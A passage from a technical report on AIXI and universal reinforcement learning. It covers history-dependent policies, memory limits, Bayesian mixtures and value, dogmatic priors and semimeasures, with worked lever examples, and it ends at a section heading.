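These bounds loosen quickly because the lower bound is multiplied by a factor C and the upper bound is divided by it. For one step, C is the smallest nonzero probability of an observation divided by the largest. For a sensor that is right 90% of the time, C is 1/9, so bounds that both start at 9 become 1 and 81. Kong and Indelman therefore also allow the guarantee to cover only the most likely observations, and the agent replans if it sees anything else. In a simulated tunnel, this let the robot skip replanning at 24% of steps, with an average return of 231.3 instead of 235.7. They describe the tunnel as a typical setting for open-loop planning,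 so robots may be able to skip replanning less often in other tasks.

### Why planners still search over sequences

Planners that search over action sequences remain useful because the number of histories grows so fast. PocMan, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze, has 4 actions and 1,024 possible observations. Over three moves, there are 64 action sequences but about 69 billion histories.

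Phan and colleagues built a planner that needs very little memory. For each future step, it records how well each action has done on average in simulations, whatever the agent might have observed before that step. With a horizon of 100 steps, it keeps 100 such records. They compared it with POMCP, a planner that builds a tree of actions and observations by random simulation. When memory was limited to fewer than 1,000 records or tree nodes, the sequence planner did best in Battleship and in RockSample, a game in which a robot has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. POMCP clearly did better in the third game, PocMan, where the ghosts mostly move at random.

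*Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that adjusts the number of records to the task. This version performed about as well as POMCP in Battleship and in a RockSample game with 11 rocks, where it needed only about 20 records.

The RockSample result is surprising because checking a rock with the sensor, like reading the sign, brings no reward in itself. But POMCP also had only a limited number of simulations per move. The experiment shows that the sequence planner can match POMCP, a practical planner, but both may still fall well short of the best policy.

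## Why does the policy depend on the entire past?

Planning takes a lot of computation, largely because there are so many possible histories. Most work in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that the present contains everything the agent needs to know. AIXI can't make that assumption, so its policy takes the whole history as input.

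### The Markov assumption

A state describes an environment at one moment, as a diagram of a chessboard does. States have the Markov property if, given the current state and action, the earlier ones would not improve a prediction of the next state:

P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, …) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

If the agent can also see the state, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that in an MDP, the agent loses nothing by choosing each action from the current state and the step number alone. The step number matters because an agent with two steps left should take a small reward nearby, while an agent with 200 steps left might do better to skip it and seek a larger one. If there is no last step and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor, the agent can ignore the step number too, as *Reinforcement Learning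 in the Real World* (2026) explains.

A chessboard diagram is not quite a complete state, because a player may castle only if the king and the rook have never moved. A programmer can fix this by adding a note about castling to the state. That works only if the programmer knows which facts about the past will matter, and nobody can know this for the class of all computable environments.

Whatever an agent forgets matters in some computable environment that AIXI considers. Suppose an agent treats two percept records of equal length, x and y, as the same. Some program outputs x or y with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and then gives a reward of 1 only for going left after x or right after y. The forgetful agent must act the same way in both cases, so it gets 1/2 on average, while an agent with the full record can get 1. This environment has very little weight if x and y are long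 and complicated, and AIXI will choose the same action after many histories anyway.

### Histories as states

The Markov property always holds if the state is the complete history, because the state then includes everything that came earlier. Hutter reads AIXI's formula with histories as the states and the environment's probabilities as the probabilities of moving from one history to the next.

The drawback of using the whole history as the state is that no state ever recurs, since each history is longer than the one before. Even single percepts will rarely recur. Hutter has in mind an agent that receives video images as percepts and lives for about 2^32 (roughly four billion) steps. There are 2^65,536 possible action-percept pairs, so the agent will encounter almost none of them.

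Ordinary learning algorithms rely on returning to the same state many times and averaging the results. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that an agent typically sees each history too few times to collect accurate statistics. AIXI doesn't need repeated visits because it learns about environments rather than states. Each candidate program makes predictions after every history, so a wrong prediction at step 10 still counts against it at step 10,000.

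### Which environment, and in what condition?

The history affects AIXI's choice in two ways. It changes the weights of the candidate environments, in favour of those that predicted the percepts well. It also determines each candidate's current state, for example where the agent is standing or whether a door is locked.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tests relatives of AIXI on a grid of tiles where both effects appear. The agent perceives only its reward and which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. There are at most 16 combinations of walls, so many tiles look alike. In one version, the agent knows the map but not which tile has a reward dispenser. It starts in the top left corner and can work out its position from its past moves. It learns about the dispenser from its rewards. If it stands on a tile and receives no reward, it gives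 less weight to the candidate environment with the dispenser there, but doesn't rule it out, because a dispenser may give rewards only some of the time.

Either effect can occur without the other. The two levers never change, so in that example the past matters only through the weights. An agent that knows for certain that a bridge will close after its thousandth crossing has no weights to adjust, but it still has to count crossings.

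When the candidates are deterministic programs, the actions so far determine what is on a program's work tape, and the percepts determine whether the program is still a candidate. For random environments, this division of roles depends on how the environments are described, because a hidden coin toss can be treated either as an unseen condition inside one random environment or as the difference between two deterministic ones.

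### A digit to remember

Suppose the first percept shows a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely. The next 998 percepts are blank, and at step 1,000 the agent receives a reward of 1 if it outputs the digit. Its other actions make no difference. With the complete history, it can get the reward every time. If its choice depends only on the last 10 percepts, or even the last 998, it sees only blanks and is right one time in ten.

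This changes if the agent can also see its own last action. It can then output the digit if the last percept shows one, and otherwise repeat the last action. The agent outputs the digit at step 2 and copies it until step 1,000, so it is always right. One step of history is enough because the agent's last action records the digit.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examines an existing test called Repeat First, which rewards an agent for repeating its first observation. Every reward depends on the first step of a test that runs for up to 831 steps, but an optimal policy may need to look back only two steps because it can repeat its previous action.

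The trick of copying the digit works only if the agent loses no reward by doing so. Suppose the agent also earns 0.01 for every 0 it outputs from step 2 to step 999. With the full history, it can output 0 until the last step and then give the digit, which earns 9.98 + 1 = 10.98. With one step of history, it must give up 9.98 to copy any digit other than 0, and it earns only 1 at the end. It does better to output 0 at every step, which earns 10.08 on average because the final answer is right only when the digit was 0.

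Ni and colleagues built a version of the T-maze, the Passive T-Maze, in which the agent sees the cue at the start and then walks down a long corridor to the junction. The agent loses reward if it falls behind schedule, so it can't use its moves to record the cue. The best policy based on the current observation alone has to guess at the junction and earns 0.5 on average, while the best policy with full memory earns 1.

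Transformers trained on this maze had access to the entire history and solved the maze at lengths of up to 1,500 steps. LSTMs, which carry a fixed-size summary from step to step, began to fail at 250 steps and did worse at the junction than guessing would.

The LSTMs had enough space to remember the cue, since their summaries had 128 numbers and the choice between two arms is a single bit. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured what networks retain in a similar maze. Most of those that kept enough information to choose correctly kept exactly one bit for a one-bit cue. But in corridors of 40 to 80 steps, only 3 to 6 of 8 training runs kept even that bit, so the hard part seems to be learning what to keep. The digit task needs only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, plus some way to recognise the last step.

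An agent's surroundings can also store information about its past. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince et al., 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows that somebody has read that far. The paper proves that an agent can drop at least one observation from any history containing an artifact without losing any information about the next observation. In its experiments, a simple learner with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path to the goal earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. These weights store what the agent has learned, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how much history an agent needs.

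### Leaving out the agent's own actions

Recall that a deterministic policy can take the percepts alone as input. The first action, a_1 = π(empty history), is fixed in advance. The second is a_2 = π(a_1 e_1), and since a_1 is already known, it depends only on e_1. The third is a_3 = π(a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2), which depends only on e_1 and e_2, and so on. Hutter therefore writes a policy as a function p from percepts to actions:

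p(e_1 … e_{t−1}) = a_1 … a_t

An agent can leave its actions out of a complete history without losing information, but not always out of a short window. In the digit example, the agent copies its previous action. To write this rule in terms of percepts alone, one replaces a_999 with a_998, then with a_997, and so on back to a_2, which came from e_1. The rewritten rule needs the first percept at step 1,000, so an agent that sees only a short window needs to see its past action instead.

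The substitution also fails for stochastic policies. Oliehoek and colleagues define such policies over actions and observations together, because the observations alone no longer determine what the agent did. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two doors and both rooms look the same, it needs a record of its choice to know which room it is in.

### When less than the whole past is enough

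Hutter calls an environment factorizable if it consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess. The probability of a percept record is then a product with one factor per episode:

μ(e_1 … e_n ‖ a_1 … a_n) = μ_1(episode 1) × μ_2(episode 2) × …

If the agent knows μ, its best action depends only on what has happened in the current episode. The agent's lifetime also makes no difference, as long as the agent plans at least to the end of the episode. Hutter considers episodic environments too restrictive to cover every problem in artificial intelligence, but says they are common in practice.

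The result requires a known environment. Against an unfamiliar opponent, earlier games don't affect the current position, but they show how the opponent plays. The agent can forget where the pieces stood in those games only if it keeps the weights it learned from them.

In some problems, the current state and the weights together are enough. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) studies environments that pick one of several MDPs at random at the start of each episode and don't tell the agent which. Let w_i be the current weight of the i-th MDP and T_i its transition probabilities. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

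Σ_i w_i T_i(s′ | s, a)

The new weights depend only on the old weights and on what just happened. The state and the weights therefore form a larger state that has the Markov property, so the agent can discard the rest of the history.

There can be far fewer possible pairs of weights than possible histories. Suppose a lever gives a reward with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Ten pulls have 1,024 possible reward records, but the weights depend only on how many pulls gave a reward, so there are just 11 possible pairs of weights.

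If the environments also have hidden conditions, the agent needs a probability for each combination of environment and condition. *ChronosPerseus* (2022) calls a probability distribution over hidden states a belief state, and notes that it contains all the information from the history that the agent needs to decide. AIXI has infinitely many candidate environments, each with its own condition. All their weights and conditions follow from the finite history, so replacing the history with a list of them would save nothing.

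A designer can also look for an abstraction, a function that sorts histories into a small number of states. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) presents this as a way to build general agents that, unlike AIXI, can run on limited resources. In *Markov Abstractions*, two histories can share a state only if, for every action, the probabilities for the next percept are the same after either history.

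That condition is too weak for an agent that keeps only the state and not the history. At step 500 of the digit task, the histories that began with 3 and with 7 both lead to another blank, whatever the agent does. They may therefore share a state under this definition, but an agent that stored only the state would have lost the digit. Such an agent also needs histories that share a state to still share one after the same action and percept.

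How much a summary must preserve also depends on its purpose. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a classification of summaries by whether they preserve predictions, the values of actions or only the best actions. Suppose that at step 1,000 the agent had to say only whether the digit was odd or even, and the screen then showed the digit again. The agent would need to remember the whole digit to predict that percept, but only one bit to choose the best action.

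### Agents that have to summarise

AIXI's history grows without limit, but every physical agent has a finite memory. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a finite machine inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change colour according to their neighbours. The agent updates its internal state after each input and chooses its output based on the input and that state. Because it has only finitely many internal states, there are patterns of input and output that it can't produce.

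In a longer version of the digit task, the agent sees ten random digits and must later repeat them all. There are 10^10 possible strings, but 33 bits of memory have only 2^33 possible states, about 8.6 billion, so an agent with 33 bits can repeat at most 86% of the strings correctly. With 34 bits, it can repeat them all.

Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that a limited agent should never stop learning. They prove this for agents that maximise "interactivity", a measure of how much an agent's past helps to predict complex future behaviour. The limit on memory applies to agents with any goal, but the proof about learning doesn't directly apply to agents that maximise reward, as AIXI does.

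Summaries are attractive because full histories take up so much memory. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) compares a Transformer that keeps its whole history with an agent that keeps a fixed-size summary and a short buffer. After 4,000 steps, the Transformer's memory is 24.58 MB and growing by about 6 KB per step, while the other agent's stays at about 250 KB.

But an agent that keeps only a summary of its past cannot recover what the summary leaves out. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses agents based on language models that replace their history with written notes. Such an agent's belief is an average over all the histories that could have led to the same notes. If the notes in the digit task said only that the digit was odd, the agent would have to guess among five equally likely digits and would be right one time in five.

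An agent that forgets its past can do better by acting at random. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes that deterministic policies are good enough for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done. But suppose an agent acts twice and earns 1 if its two actions differ, and it has no memory and can't tell the first step from the second. Any deterministic policy takes the same action both times and earns 0, while tossing a coin at each step earns 1/2 on average.

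## How is a policy valued when the environment is unknown?

An agent that knew its environment could calculate how much reward each policy would earn there. AIXI has only a weighted list of candidate environments, so it values a policy by its weighted average reward across all of them. Every percept changes the weights and can also change which action the policy chooses next.

### The universal mixture

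Let w_ν be the weight of environment ν before the agent has seen anything. Every weight is positive, and together they add up to at most 1. The universal mixture ξ gives a string of percepts the probability

ξ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t)

Every environment in the sum receives the same actions. Each gives the percepts some probability, which counts in proportion to the environment's weight.

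In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe two ways to get the weights from a universal machine. One is to set w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that picks out ν from a list of all the environments. The other is to add up 2^(−ℓ) over individual programs, as in AIXI's formula. They call the two definitions equivalent, though not necessarily equal. The list includes environments that may stop producing percepts, which the next section covers.

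Aslanides points out that ξ is itself an environment, since it takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept. A policy therefore has a value in ξ, as it does in any other environment, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ.

### Posterior weights

Once the agent has a history h = a_1 e_1 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1}, some environments have done better than others at predicting it. The posterior weight of ν is

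w_ν(h) = w_ν ν(e_1 … e_{t−1} ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1}) / ξ(e_1 … e_{t−1} ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1})

The numerator is ν's starting weight times the probability of the percepts so far under ν. The denominator is the sum of these products over all environments, so the posterior weights add up to 1.

The agent can also update the weights one percept at a time. After action a and percept e, it multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a). The weight rises if ν gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and falls if it gave a lower one. If ν gave the percept probability zero, its weight drops to zero and stays there. Aslanides compares this to Karl Popper's account of science, in which observations refute conjectures. Most updates are smaller. For example, suppose a lever pays with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in another, and each environment has weight 0.5. A single payment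 changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

### Value

For an agent with lifetime m, the value of policy π in environment ν from history h is

V_ν^π(h) = Σ_{e_t … e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) ν(e_t … e_m | h ‖ a_t … a_m)

The sum runs over every string of percepts that could follow h, and a_t … a_m are the actions π gives along that string. The bracketed term is the reward on that string, and the last factor is the string's probability. Rewards before step t don't count, because no policy can change them.

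Leike and Hutter also cover agents that act forever. They multiply each reward by a discount, where the discounts over all steps have a finite sum, and divide the total by the sum of the remaining discounts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value.

To value a policy in an unknown environment, one puts ξ in place of ν. The result has a simple form:

V_ξ^π(h) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) V_ν^π(h)

A policy's value in the mixture is therefore the average of its values in the separate environments, with the posterior weights as the weights.

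To prove this, take any string of future percepts and the actions π gives along it. Under ξ, its probability given h is the probability of the whole record divided by the probability of the part before step t:

ξ(e_t … e_m | h ‖ a_t … a_m) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m) / ξ(e_1 … e_{t−1} ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1})

Each ν(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m) is the probability ν gave to the past percepts times the probability it gives to the future ones. The first of these factors, multiplied by w_ν and divided by the denominator, is the posterior weight w_ν(h). This leaves

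ξ(e_t … e_m | h ‖ a_t … a_m) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) ν(e_t … e_m | h ‖ a_t … a_m)

Multiplying both sides by r_t + … + r_m and summing over all percept strings gives the identity. For agents with no last step, Leike and Hutter work backwards from the infinite future, where the remaining discounts shrink to zero.

The identity uses only the weights at h, even though the agent will go on learning. Later learning affects the value through π, which can give different actions after different percepts.

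The same π appears in every term of the average. The agent can't follow one policy in one environment and another policy elsewhere, because a policy takes a history as input and not the name of the environment. It can act differently in two environments only after they have produced different percepts. The best value in the mixture is therefore at most the average of the best values in the separate environments:

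max_π Σ_ν w_ν(h) V_ν^π(h) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν(h) max_π V_ν^π(h)

The right-hand side is what an agent could expect if somebody were about to tell it which environment it was in.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use rules about bets to argue for judging a policy by its average over environments rather than by its worst environment, which a cautious designer might prefer. A bet pays r_j if environment j is the true one, and r_j may be negative. They require that an agent be willing to accept any bet that can't lose, any multiple of an acceptable bet, and any two acceptable bets together. With one more rule, about taking the opposite side of a bet, they prove that the agent must behave as if it had a fixed weight p_j for each environment. The agent is willing to accept a bet if Σ p_j r_j is positive and refuses it if the sum is negative. The proof assumes that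 the payoffs shrink towards zero along the list of environments, and it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

### Three programs

Suppose that an agent has two levers, L and R, and a lifetime of three steps. Its only percept is a reward of 1 or 0, and it has three candidate programs:

- A, 2 bits long, gives 1 for L at every step.
- B, 3 bits long, gives 1 for R at every step.
- C, 3 bits long, gives 1 for L at steps 1 and 3 and for R at step 2.

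Their Solomonoff weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to 1/2, so rescaling doubles them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The expectimax calculation starts from the last step, step 3. By then the agent always knows which action to take, because the first reward shows whether the program is B. If it is, R gives a reward of 1. If it isn't, L does, since A and C agree on odd steps. The last step is therefore worth 1 on every branch.

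At step 2, an agent that has identified B pulls R and earns 1 for certain. Otherwise A has weight (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 and C has weight 1/3, so L pays with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3. Adding 1 for the last step gives the last two columns of this table:

| First action | First reward | Probability | Programs left | Value if L is next | Value if R is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 3/4 | A (2/3), C (1/3) | 5/3 | 4/3 |
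| L | 0 | 1/4 | B | 1 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 1/4 | B | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 3/4 | A (2/3), C (1/3) | 5/3 | 4/3 |

The agent learns the same thing whether it pulls L or R first, so the last two steps are worth 3/4 × 5/3 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.75 either way. The first pull adds 3/4 if it is L and 1/4 if it is R, so starting with L is worth 2.5 and starting with R is worth 2.

The best policy starts with L. If that gives 0, the policy chooses R for the other two steps. If it gives 1, the policy chooses L for the other two steps, even if the second pull gives 0. Only C gives 1 and then 0 for two pulls of L, and C gives 1 for L at step 3. The simpler rule "repeat a lever that gives 1, otherwise switch" would change to R in that case, and is worth 2.25.

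Sunehag and Hutter picture the choice of a policy as a grid with a row for each policy and a column for each environment. Some of the rows here are:

| Policy | In A (1/2) | In B (1/4) | In C (1/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| L, R, L | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R, R, R | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| L, then R, R after a 0, or L, L after a 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

None of the eight action sequences is worth more than 2. The best policy earns the same as L, L, L in A and C, but in B it switches to R after the first reward and earns 2 instead of 0. Since B has weight 1/4, this adds 0.5 to the policy's value.

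An agent that knew the program would always earn 3, by playing L, L, L in A, R, R, R in B and L, R, L in C. The best policy earns one less in B because it has to choose the same lever for all three programs at step 1. It also earns one less in C because, at step 2, A and C have produced the same history but reward different levers. Each loss lowers the average total by 1/4, which accounts for the gap between 2.5 and 3.

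### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

An environment's posterior weight depends on the probabilities it gave to the percepts that occurred. The formula has no factor for the actions, because environments don't assign them probabilities. When the agent decides to pull L, the weights stay at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and they change only when the reward arrives. If the decision itself raised the weight of A, the agent could become more confident that L gives a reward just by choosing L.

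AIXI avoids this mistake by construction, but agents with a different kind of hypothesis can make it. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) gives Solomonoff weights to programs that write the whole transcript, actions as well as observations. These programs assign probabilities to the agent's actions, so the agent could update on its own actions. Ortega avoids this by multiplying each weight only by the probabilities of the observations.

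His argument uses two programs that make the same predictions about how the world responds to every action but different predictions about what the agent will do. Suppose they start with equal weights, and the first gives pulling L a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. The agent pulls L. If it counted its own action as evidence, the first program's weight would rise to 0.9, although the agent had learned nothing about the world.

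The error would also compound, because Ortega's agent draws its actions from the weighted mixture of the programs' predictions. Its chance of pulling L was 0.5 before the update and would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after it. Under Ortega's rule, the weights don't change, so the chance stays at 0.5.

Ortega puts this in the language of causation. An action is an intervention: the agent sets its value, so the value carries no information about which program is true. Other people's actions are different. If the agent watches somebody else pull the levers, what they do is part of its observations and counts as evidence. (Some agents do treat their own actions as evidence, and a later section covers them.)

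Ortega presents his agent as an alternative to AIXI that doesn't maximise reward and treats rewards as just one kind of observation. At certain points in the transcript, a coin toss decides whether the world or the agent writes the next piece, and the agent can't tell in advance which it will be. The agent therefore learns to write its own pieces from the ones the world writes. Ortega proves a bound on how far, in total, the agent's actions depart from what the world would have written in its place. If the coin is fair, the world always has exactly one possible continuation, and the true program has a starting weight of 2^(−100), the agent can expect to make at most 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69 mistakes, however long it runs. Ortega says the bound does not guarantee high reward or safety.

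The guarantee applies to actions because the agent sometimes sees the right one demonstrated. AIXI gets no demonstrations, so it has to learn what an action does by taking it.

### What the agent learns, and what it may never learn

AIXI's predictions become accurate for the policy it follows. The mixture ξ includes the true environment μ with weight w_μ, so ξ gives any sequence of percepts at least w_μ times the probability that μ gives it. Over the agent's whole life, the mixture's total excess surprise relative to μ is therefore at most log₂(1/w_μ) bits.

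In the three-program example, the limits are 1 bit for A and 2 bits each for B and C. If B is the true program and the agent pulls L, it receives a reward of 0, to which the mixture gave a probability of 1/4. This uses up both bits, and every later prediction is certain and correct. If C is true, the best policy yields rewards of 1, 0 and 1, to which the mixture gives probabilities of 3/4, 1/3 and 1, and the product of these is again 1/4.

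As with Solomonoff's predictor, a finite total means that the errors die away. Aslanides and Leike and Hutter state the result for values. If the agent follows π in the true environment μ, then with probability 1

V_ξ^π(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

The agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. This is called on-policy convergence, and it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for actions the agent doesn't take.

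Suppose L always gives a reward of 0.5, while R always gives either 1 or 0. The agent has 50 steps and assigns a weight of 0.01 to the environment where R gives 1. It could try R once and go back to L if R gives 0. Compared with always pulling L, this gains 0.5 at each of the 50 steps with probability 0.01, and loses 0.5 once with probability 0.99. The expected gain is 0.25 and the expected loss is 0.495, so the best policy never tries R. If R in fact gives 1, the agent gets a total reward of 25 when it could have got 50. All its predictions come true, and the weight of the true environment stays at 0.01, because both environments give the same rewards for L.

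In this example a longer life would solve the problem, since trying R is worthwhile over 100 steps or more. An agent that discounts the future may never find such exploration worthwhile. Aslanides cites a theorem of Laurent Orseau's that, for any starting weights, there is a computable environment in which AIXI's policy is, from some step onward, worth 1/2 less than the best policy on a scale from 0 to 1. At some point the agent judges that its policy is good enough and that exploring further would lose more reward than it is likely to gain. Kim and Lee cite a related result that, if ε is less than 1/4, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to eventually stay within ε of the best value in every computable environment.

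### The dogmatic prior

So far the agent has missed something because it was reasonably sceptical. With a badly chosen universal machine it can miss almost everything.

We can add a fourth candidate, P, to the three programs, with a weight of 0.9. A, B and C then share the remaining 0.1 in their old proportions. As long as the agent pulls R, P gives rewards with the same probabilities as the old mixture. After the first pull of L, P gives a reward of 0 forever.

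Pulling L first is now worth only 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, while pulling R throughout is worth 1, so the agent pulls R. Suppose the true program is A, so the reward is 0. That reward had the same probability under P as under the other three together, so P's weight is still 0.9. Continuing with R is worth at least 1/3, because C might be true, while changing to L is worth 0.1 × 5/3 = 1/6. The agent pulls R again and gets 0 again. It tries L only at the last step, when it expects nothing more from R. It earns 1 in total, when it could have earned 3.

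Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to AIXI with any computable policy π in place of "always pull R". They define an environment ν that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. They then build a new mixture:

ξ′ = (1/2) ν + (ε/2) ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. Each percept has the same probability under ν and ξ as long as the agent follows π, so the posterior weights of ν and ξ stay fixed at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

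If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so by the linearity of value, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth V_ξ^π(h) in both ν and ξ. If this is more than ε, π's action is the only optimal one.

With ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a weight of about 99%. It will keep to a policy it expects to earn 2% of the maximum reward, because it believes anything else would earn less than 1%. Leike and Hutter note that in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

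On-policy convergence still holds here, but it only teaches the agent exactly how little π earns.

The same change to the weights would barely affect a predictor. With ε = 0.01, it multiplies every original weight by 0.005, as if each program were about eight bits longer. By Solomonoff's theorem, this adds less than 3 to the bound on the total squared error. The data correct a predictor's bias because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it chose. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike concludes that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee against a bad choice of machine.

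Two kinds of agent avoid the problem of a dogmatic prior. An agent that looks only one step ahead can't be deterred by a threat about the future, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with such a horizon succeeds at prediction. The second kind looks further and further ahead as it ages, and each of its possible environments is a Markov decision process in which it can always get back to where it was. Its policy approaches the best one because no mistake is permanent and it eventually gains more from exploring than it loses.

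Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime m. With two actions, the bad machine reads m random bits before each program, one for each time step, and swaps the agent's action when the bit is 1. Because the bits are random, the agent's choice of action doesn't affect the probabilities of its percepts, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and no longer makes every policy optimal if the lifetime exceeds m.

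### Optimal by whose weights?

Hutter had argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which he wrote with Shane Legg, measures an agent's intelligence by its value averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. In this report's notation, that average is V_ξ^π at the empty history. AIXI scores highest by definition, provided it uses the same weights as the measure.

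Leike and Hutter show that when the weights are allowed to differ, for any version of the measure some universal machine gives an AIXI whose score is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, for any AIXI, one can choose a measure that puts nearly all its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores close to 0, while policies that start with a different action score close to 1. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is also a measure on which it scores close to the highest possible.

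Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. Suppose a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would have to choose different actions at some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

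They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal machine. This doesn't contradict Genewein and colleagues, who claim only that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the given weights. But their claim nearly restates AIXI's definition, and it doesn't imply that an agent with those weights will do well in its actual environment.

A natural objection is that nobody would choose such a perverse machine, and there is some evidence that ordinary choices are safe. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but they found little effect on the ranking of simple agents with natural machines. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness later described a practical test that samples programs from a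 simple universal machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. However, they had tried only one basic machine, and they call the result a single data point. The result also concerns how the measure ranks simple agents, whereas the dogmatic prior affects an agent that plans with the weights.

Nobody has said in general which machines are natural. Markus Müller looked for weights that would stay stable when universal machines simulate one another at random, and found that there are none. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with little overhead, but the result would then depend on the reference machine. This requirement would also still allow some dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine needs only a few extra bits to run ordinary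 programs when ε = 0.01. For running the dogmatic machine's programs on the reference machine, Leike and Hutter's bound on the overhead grows with the length of the program for π, so a dogma as simple as "always pull R" adds little.

The other remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation would lead it to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Aslanides reports that this agent's expected shortfall from the best policy goes to zero in every computable environment, but it can be slow. In his simulated grid with a single reward dispenser, none of 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps, and the agent took much longer to get started than an approximation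 of AIXI.

More exploration can also do lasting harm. An agent that tries everything will sooner or later try something it can't undo. The usual test of long-run success doesn't penalise this, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent caught in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal, since no policy does better from there.

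## What is a policy worth if the environment may stop responding?

Programs A, B and C each returned a reward after every pull of a lever. Many other programs stop responding at some point, for example by halting after their tenth percept or going into an endless loop. The history then ends with an action that gets no percept. To value a policy, one has to decide what such an unfinished history is worth.

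### Programs that stop

Suppose C halted after its first reward. Once the agent has pulled L and received 1, A has weight 2/3 and C has weight 1/3. If the agent pulls L again, A gives a reward of 1 and C produces no percept. The mixture therefore assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of 1 and probability 0 to a reward of 0, and the remaining 1/3 is not assigned to any percept.

A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may fall short of one in this way. After history h and action a, the missing probability is

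L_ν(h a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h a)

Unreliable programs can't simply be left out of the mixture, because no algorithm can identify them all. A program that has run for a billion steps without output may still produce some on the next step, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish.

An algorithm also can't list all the reliable programs, those that always respond, without including others. If it could, one could write a program whose n-th percept differs from the n-th percept of the n-th program on the list. This new program would always respond but differ from every program on the list, so the list would be incomplete.

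Hutter builds the universal mixture from the larger class of programs that may or may not stop, because an algorithm can list that class. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this means accepting the defective programs along with the rest.

Treating "the history ends here" as a possible outcome recovers ordinary probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. This distribution gives each finite history the probability that the semimeasure assigns to it but not to any of its continuations. It does not determine how much a finite history is worth.

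### The iterative and the recursive value

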